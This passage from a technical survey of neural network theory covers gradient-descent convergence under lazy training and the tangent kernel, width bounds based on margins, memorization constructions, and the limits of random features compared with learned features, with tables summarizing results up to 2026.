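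In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2020) prove a stronger result for uniform points on the sphere, when n is at most a fixed power of d. Once md exceeds n by a polylogarithmic factor, all the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are close to those at infinite width. In their experiments with ReLU units and 20 input dimensions, the matrix abruptly became invertible when md passed n, and the training error vanished at the same point. These results concern the linearized network and carry over to gradient descent on the network itself only if the initialization keeps training lazy.

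For deep networks, Bombari and colleagues report that Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar proved that the tangent kernel is well conditioned whenever a single layer has about n units, where n is the number of training examples. Their proof needs the matrix of that layer's outputs to have rank n, which is impossible with fewer than n units. A network this wide usually has many more than n parameters.

Bombari and colleagues avoid the wide layer by using the derivatives with respect to the weights between the last two hidden layers, which have m₁ and m₂ units. An input's derivative vector contains the product of each of m₁ features with each of m₂ numbers from backpropagation, so it has m₁m₂ entries. It is therefore enough for m₁m₂ to exceed the number of data points, n, by a factor of a power of ln n. Ignoring logarithms, a million data points need two layers of 1,000 units instead of one layer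 of a million. The proof subtracts the average from each factor and from their product, which leaves vectors that behave like independent random vectors without a common direction. With a suitable initialization, gradient descent then reaches zero training error.

The theorem assumes a smooth activation, independent inputs from a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, and layers that widen by at most a constant factor from one to the next. The last assumption limits n to about d². The logarithm is raised to the eighth power, and ln⁸ n is about 190 million for 50,000 points. The theorem describes how the required network size grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the size needed for a real dataset.

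### A margin instead of an eigenvalue

Classification requires only the right sign at each point, so a positive λ₀ is more than it needs. Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019), in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, replace it with a margin in the tangent kernel's space. For the ReLU, the assumption is that some function

f(x) = E[v(w) · x; w · x > 0],

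in which v(w) has length at most 1 for every w, satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ γ at every training point. The average counts only the draws with w · x > 0. Two identical inputs with the same label make λ₀ zero but do not affect the margin γ. In the other direction, a positive λ₀ always implies a positive margin, though possibly a small one.

Nitanda and colleagues studied smooth activations, with a width that grows at least as fast as 1/ε for an error rate of ε on new data. For two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, need a width of only

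m ≥ (65,536/γ⁸) (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))²

to bring the average training loss down to ε, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The number of points enters only through a logarithm.

The proof compares the trained weights with reference weights that separate the data, much as the earlier proof for a frozen hidden layer did, and the width matters in two places:

- **The margin at the start.** The function f has bounded coefficients, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With m units, the sampled version of f has a margin of at least γ − √(2 ln(n/δ)/m) at every training point.
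- **Switching units.** Up to logarithms, each weight vector moves by at most order 1/(γ²√m). For any input, at most about the same fraction of the units switches, and each of them changes the output by at most the distance moved divided by √m. Together they change it by order 1/(γ⁴√m), which is small once m is well above 1/γ⁸.

The largest possible margin is 1/2, because half of all weight vectors are inactive on any given input. With this margin and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 3.2 billion hidden units to classify 1,000 points correctly and 8 billion for a million points, so 1,000 times as much data requires only 2.5 times the width.

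A network with far fewer than n parameters cannot fit every labelling of n points. The theorem is consistent with this because γ depends on the labels, and small networks are enough only for the few labellings that a simple function can separate. Averaging the n margin conditions shows that γ is at most the length of the vector (1/n) Σ yᵢΨ(xᵢ), where Ψ(xᵢ) is the feature vector of xᵢ. If the labels are random signs, the cross terms average to zero and the mean squared length is 1/(2n). The margin is therefore of order 1/√n or less, and the width 1/γ⁸ is at least of order n⁴. For 1,000 points with γ = 1/√(2n), the formula gives a width of about 2 × 10²⁰ units.

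Ji and Telgarsky give an example in which the labels do have this structure. Each label depends on two of the d coordinates through an exclusive-or rule, and the other coordinates are random signs. The margin is at least 1/(60d), even if the training set contains all 2^d possible inputs, so the required width grows as a power of ln n instead of n. They also show that the width must depend on the margin to some extent in this kind of proof. With at most √(d − 2)/4 hidden units, the initial features have an even chance of failing to separate four chosen points. Gradient descent might still succeed in such a network, but only by changing its features.

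In October 2025, Li and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with L hidden layers. The width they require is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ up to logarithms, compared with L²²/γ⁸ in earlier work by Chen and colleagues. For ten layers, this reduces the width by a factor of a million. The exponents come from the error of the linear approximation, which is of order L^(8/3)D^(4/3)/m^(1/6) if the weights stay within a distance D of their initial values. The sixth root arises in the same way as in the calculation for two-layer ReLU networks. The reference weights lie at a distance of order 1/γ from the initial values, so keeping the error below a constant requires m to be of order L¹⁶/γ⁸.

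The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For random inputs, it also leaves out λ₀, which is then of order 1.

| Result | Width | Data | Activation | Loss | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | No parallel inputs | ReLU | Squared | Hidden |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | No parallel inputs | ReLU | Squared | Hidden |
| Song and Yang | n²/λ₀⁴ | Nearly perpendicular inputs | ReLU | Squared | Hidden |
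| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | Random, n up to order d² | ReLU | Squared | Hidden |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n²/d | Random, n up to order d² | Smooth | Squared | Hidden |
| Razborov | Larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | Random | ReLU | Squared | Hidden, or both layers |
| Daniely | n/d | Random inputs and labels | Most, including ReLU | Hinge | Both layers, large output weights |
| Montanari and Zhong | n/d | Random | Nonlinear | Squared | Hidden, linearized network only |
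| Bombari and colleagues | √n in each of two layers | Random, n up to order d² | Smooth | Squared | All layers, special initialization |
| Ji and Telgarsky | 1/γ⁸ | Margin γ | ReLU | Logistic | Hidden |
| Li and colleagues | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | Margin γ | ReLU | Logistic | All hidden layers |

### Networks with freely chosen weights

Even n parameters are more than a network needs if one may choose its weights after seeing the data. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, consider any n points in the unit ball that are at least s apart, with labels from C classes. For a fixed input dimension, they construct ReLU networks of width m and depth L that fit all the labels, with m²L² ln m of order

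n (ln(1/s) + ln C).

If 1/s and C grow no faster than a power of n, a network of constant width needs a depth of order √(n ln n), and so √n parameters up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues had already reached this count, but the new construction also allows wider, shallower networks.

The network works like a lookup table:

1. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line and stretches it until the points are at least 2 apart. The whole-number part of a point's position then identifies the point.
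2. The next layers find the block of neighbouring points that contains the input. For each block, the network stores two long whole numbers. One strings together the binary digits of all the positions in the block, and the other does the same for the labels.
3. The remaining layers extract these digits step by step, compare each position with that of the input and output the label that belongs to the match.

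A few weights are enough because each can encode many labels. For a million points in three dimensions with separation s = 0.01 and two classes, one choice of Yang and Yang's parameters gives 138 points per block, and the number that encodes their positions has 7,176 binary digits. A standard double-precision number holds 53. The network is 22 units wide and 22,771 layers deep and has about 11 million weights, so the slower growth in parameters gives a smaller network only for much larger datasets. A network needs on the order of n parameters again if 1/s grows exponentially with n at a fast enough rate, or if the labels can be arbitrary real numbers.

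Such networks are sensitive to small changes in their inputs. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) require the right label everywhere within some radius of each data point. For widths below the input dimension, they prove that the radius a network of width m can guarantee for n data points, relative to the distance between differently labelled points, shrinks roughly as n^(−2/m). A network of width 12, as in the construction of Vardi and colleagues, therefore tolerates smaller changes as the dataset grows. Keeping the radius at a fixed fraction of the distance requires a width of order ln n, if the input dimension is fixed.

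These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. A construction can encode the labels in the digits of the weights, whereas gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. The tangent-kernel proofs cannot show that gradient descent fits arbitrary labels with fewer than n parameters. They rely on the network behaving, near its starting point, like a linear model with one feature per parameter, and a linear model with P weights cannot produce every pattern of signs on more than P points. A proof for fewer than n parameters would have to track the weights far enough from their starting point for the features to change.

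## What random features cannot learn efficiently

Lazy training keeps a network's features close to their random starting values. This makes it possible to prove that a wide network fits its training data, but it also limits what the network can learn to predict.

### Fitting labels and predicting new ones

A proof that a network can fit any labels also applies to random labels, so it can't explain why the network predicts well on new inputs. An explanation has to involve the target function. If the target lies in the kernel space and has a moderate norm, about √n ln n random features predict nearly as well as the exact kernel. The harder cases are functions that the kernel can represent only with a very large norm.

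Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, argue that the lazy-training proofs then available cover only functions that random features can already learn. They also prove a positive result of this kind, showing that a two-layer network learns polynomials of degree k with bounded coefficients. The number of hidden units in their theorem grows as d^(12k²), which is polynomial in d for any fixed degree but is already d^48 for quadratic functions.

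### Approximating a single ReLU unit

Even a linear target requires more random features than trained ones. Let the target be w* · x, where w* has length 1, and the features be wᵢ · x, where the directions wᵢ are random. Weighted sums of N such features can produce only weight vectors in a random N-dimensional subspace, which captures a fraction N/d of the squared length of w* on average. With d = 1,000, 500 features therefore miss half of that squared length on average. A single trained unit can represent the target exactly, because training can align its weight vector with w*.

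For a nonlinear unit, the cost can be exponential in d. In Yehudai and Shamir's main theorem, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the target is

max(0, w* · x + b*), with ‖w*‖ = d³ and |b*| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1.

If a weighted sum Σ uᵢψᵢ(x) of N random features approximates this target with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with high probability

N · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest weight must be exponential in d. The features can be any functions of Wx, where W is a matrix of random directions, as long as their size is not itself exponential in d. They can even be the outputs of deep networks with random weights.

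The theorem first fixes the bias b*, then allows any weight vector w* of the stated length, and only then draws the features, so the target does not depend on the draw. A second theorem covers features from any distribution, including the tangent features of a ReLU network. In that theorem, w* can depend on the distribution but not on the draw.

The proof replaces the ReLU unit by a zigzag wave:

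1. Take a function of w · x that zigzags between −1 and 1 with period 4, where w has length d. Since w · x has standard deviation d, the inputs cover many periods. The mean square of the wave is at least 1/6.
2. Waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated, so a fixed function can correlate noticeably with only a tiny share of them. For a random direction, the average squared correlation is exponentially small in d. By symmetry, the same is true for a fixed wave and a random feature.
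3. Expanding the square shows that the error of a weighted sum of features is at least 1/6 − 2N · maxᵢ |uᵢ| · exp(−cd). A small error therefore requires an exponentially large N · maxᵢ |uᵢ|.
4. The wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLU units with the same weight vector and different biases, minus a constant. If moderate weights could approximate every one of these units accurately, they could also approximate the wave. At least one unit must therefore be hard to approximate. Multiplying it by d² gives the lengths in the theorem.

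The fourth step finds a hard bias for each draw, but that bias could differ between draws. By counting alone, we can conclude only that some single bias is hard for at least about one draw in 6d², which is weaker than the high probability in the theorem.

The theorem also concerns very accurate approximation. With d = 100, w* · x has a typical size of a million, while the allowed root-mean-square error is 0.14. Dividing both by d³ gives a typical size of about 1 and an allowed error of 0.14/d³, or about 10⁻⁷. A rougher approximation might need far fewer features. The theorem does not settle whether a moderate number of features with enormous weights would be enough, but Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that it would not.

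### The low-degree barrier

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) calculated how accurately N random features can approximate a target function. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and their hidden weight vectors have random directions. If N is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), for a whole number ℓ, then as d grows, the best weighted sum of the features captures exactly the part of the target that polynomials of degree at most ℓ can represent. This result assumes unlimited data, so the remaining error comes entirely from the features.

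The table applies it to a target consisting of one ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias. The features are shifted ReLUs, max(0, w · x − 0.5). The percentages are limits for large d.

| Number of features | With d = 100 | Share of the target's variance not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Between d and d² | 100 to 10,000 | 27% |
| Between d² and d⁴ | 10,000 to 100 million | 3.3% |
| Between d⁴ and d⁶ | 100 million to a trillion | 1.4% |

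Relatively few random features can roughly approximate a ReLU unit because a quadratic function captures almost 97% of the unit's variance. Cutting the remaining error by slightly more than half requires 10,000 times as many features. The two lower bounds are consistent because the required number of features scales with a higher power of d as the allowed error shrinks.

Targets without a low-degree part, such as x₁³ − 3x₁, are harder for random features to learn. This function depends on a single coordinate but is almost uncorrelated with every linear and quadratic function. In 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 linearly independent spherical harmonics of degree 3. Random weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average the features capture the same share of every cubic harmonic. N features span at most N dimensions, so this share is at most N/171,600. Even 10,000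 features therefore capture less than 6% of the target on average, whatever the activation.

The same counting argument applies to tangent features, except that each hidden unit supplies d features. With 1,000 units, they could in principle capture up to 58% of the cubic function. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that tangent features can fit polynomials one degree higher than ordinary random features can with the same number of units, but have no advantage when the number of trained weights is the same.

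The same limit holds at infinite width, with the number of training points, n, in place of N. A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, xᵢ), so with 10,000 random training points it again captures less than 6% of the cubic function. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every kernel unchanged by rotations, including the tangent kernels of deep fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights. Such a kernel needs roughly d³ examples, or a million in 100 dimensions, to do better than a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁.

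In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues with up to 100 input dimensions, random features predicted a quadratic function no better than a constant did. Tangent features learned the quadratic function but failed on a cubic one. A network with hidden weights along the coordinate axes did much better on the cubic function, but the researchers chose those weights using their knowledge of the target. This shows that good hidden weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

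### What training the hidden weights adds

For a single ReLU unit, we can calculate how gradient descent finds the right direction. Train one unit, max(0, w · x), to match the target max(0, w* · x), where w* has length 1. Assume unlimited Gaussian data, very small steps and a loss of half the mean squared error. The arc-cosine kernel gives the average product of the two units, and differentiating the loss gives

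dw/dt = (1/(2π)) ((π − θ) w* + sin θ · w/‖w‖) − w/2,

where θ is the angle between w and w*. The first term pulls the weight vector towards the target, so the angle changes at the rate

dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ/(2π‖w‖).

In high dimensions, a random weight vector w starts almost perpendicular to the target vector w*. If w has length 1, training initially shrinks the angle θ between them by about 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees, per unit of time, regardless of the dimension d. As θ approaches zero, the length of w approaches 1 and the unit converges to the target. Frozen units stay almost perpendicular to w*, so the output weights have to combine a huge number of them to approximate the target.

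Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single unit learns such targets efficiently. Together with their lower bound, this proves a gap between fixed features and a network trained by gradient descent, not just between two classes of functions. The trained model has the same form as the target, which makes the target easier to learn.

*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves a related result for a network with two ReLU units and a linear target. Gradient descent trains both layers from a small random start, using the same data at every step. If the number of examples is proportional to d, both hidden weight vectors align with the target's direction with high probability. Fixed random features can also learn a linear function from about d examples, but they need about d units instead of two.

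In wider networks, many units can end up sharing a few directions. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with noise and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). If training converges, the hidden weights and biases lie along finitely many directions that depend on the training data, but the paper does not prove that training converges from a given starting point.

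Even infinitely wide networks can learn features if the output factor is 1/m instead of 1/√m. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as widely accepted. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) studies partial training by comparing one and two gradient steps on the hidden layer. Daniely's layer-by-layer theorem overcomes the limit of a single frozen layer by drawing new random features of the previous layer's predictions.

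In 2018 experiments by Chizat and colleagues, linearized image classifiers were much less accurate than networks with standard training. The low-degree barrier does not directly explain this gap, because photographs are not spread uniformly over a sphere. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if inputs lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, the number of random features needed might depend on the dimension of that subspace instead of d.

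### Convergence results outside lazy training

The lower bounds concern prediction, so they do not weaken the proofs that wide networks fit their training data. For finite ReLU networks in particular, kernel-type proofs still give the most complete guarantees in many settings. They assume random initial weights, specify a sufficient width and show how fast gradient descent reaches zero or nearly zero training loss. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) write in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that a general theory for finite networks "remains elusive" without lazy scaling, a favourable starting point or special structure.

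Researchers are also still extending kernel-type results. With the cross-entropy loss and ordinary labels, the loss approaches zero only if the outputs grow without limit, so the weights eventually leave the lazy region. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that a penalty on the distance from the starting weights keeps very wide networks lazy. Smoothed labels have the same effect. For two classes with target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is smallest when the outputs differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the difference does not need to grow without limit.

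Other 2026 papers allow the weights to move much further, but several of them guarantee less about where training ends. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers networks of any width and depth, with any data and any starting weights. The loss can curve more sharply as the weights grow, so no fixed step size is safe everywhere. Mu and Klabjan bound the change in the gradient by a polynomial in the size of the weights, and shrink the steps accordingly. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most of order T^(−1/L) for a network with L layers. By this bound, reducing it tenfold can take 100 times as many steps with two layers and 10 billion times as many with ten.

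A small gradient does not imply a small loss. Consider a model with one weight w that outputs w³ and whose target output is 1. The loss is half the squared error, (w³ − 1)²/2, and its slope is 3w²(w³ − 1). If training starts at w = −1 and takes small steps, w rises towards 0 and slows down because the slope approaches zero there. The loss approaches 1/2, although it would be zero at w = 1.

This example also shows a limit of the results in Wang (2026). *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* proves that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, for many architectures, including transformers. The theorem assumes a condition on the loss near some stationary point and step sizes small enough for the local curvature. The paper also proves that every stationary point is a global minimum, except possibly in a set of weights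 with zero volume. In the example, this set contains only w = 0. Almost no starting point lies in it, but training from any negative w converges to it.

Petit and colleagues prove that if training converges, it converges to a global minimum, both for infinitely wide two-layer networks and for a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. They do not prove that training converges. The initial units cover all possible weights, so if the loss is not minimal, some of them can reduce it by growing. Those units would keep growing, so training could not converge at that point. The guarantee in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025), which covers deep networks that learn features, also holds only if training converges.

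Two further papers show that training can reach or approach a global minimum at finite width when the method or the model is restricted. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, replace ordinary gradient descent with a Gauss–Newton-type method, which corrects each step for the way the weights affect the output. They divide training into small problems and assume that each has a best solution close to the current weights. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, study a two-layer network with about d² examples and a penalty on the weights. They find a threshold width above which training reaches a global minimum, while narrower networks get stuck at a higher loss. Part of their derivation is not rigorous, but simulations support it.

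*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kernel-type guarantees. Its proof also requires a well-conditioned tangent kernel, but does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. Training follows the gradient in very small steps, with constant random noise of strength 1/β and a pull towards zero weights. In the long run, the distribution of the weights approaches the initial distribution reweighted by exp(−β · loss).

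An inequality inspired by the second law of thermodynamics then limits how likely a rare event can become. If the event has probability q at the start and the initial loss is moderate, its probability at any later time is at most a constant times

q^(1/(β+1)).

With β = 1,000 and q = exp(−10,000), this is about 0.00005 times the constant. The event here is that the tangent kernel's Gram matrix is badly conditioned. The probability of this event at initialization falls exponentially with the width, so a width proportional to β, with further factors that depend on the data, keeps it unlikely throughout training. The average loss therefore falls exponentially to a floor set by the noise. Less noise lowers the floor but requires a wider network. For shallow networks, the loss goes to zero if the noise eventually stops.

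The table compares the assumptions of the 2026 results. K is the Gram matrix of the first hidden layer's random features, and the widths omit constant and logarithmic factors. None of these results covers the ReLU, though many of the kernel-type proofs do.

| Result | Width | Activation | Training | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Klabjan | Any | Smooth | Gradient descent with adapted steps | Stationary point, possibly at infinity |
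| Wang | One layer wider than nd, for d-dimensional inputs and outputs | Analytic, such as tanh or GELU | Gradient descent | Near a stationary point |
| Petit and colleagues | Infinite | Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU | Very small steps | Global minimum, if training converges |
| Zheng and colleagues | Any fixed width, under local conditions | Twice differentiable | Gauss–Newton-type | Near a global minimum |
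| Martin and colleagues | Proportional to d, above a threshold | Quadratic | Very small steps | Global minimum of the penalized loss |
| Tsipory and colleagues | βn/λmin(K), with β at least n/λmin(K) | Smooth, and bounded in the last hidden layer | Very small steps with noise | Loss floor; zero for shallow networks once the noise stops |
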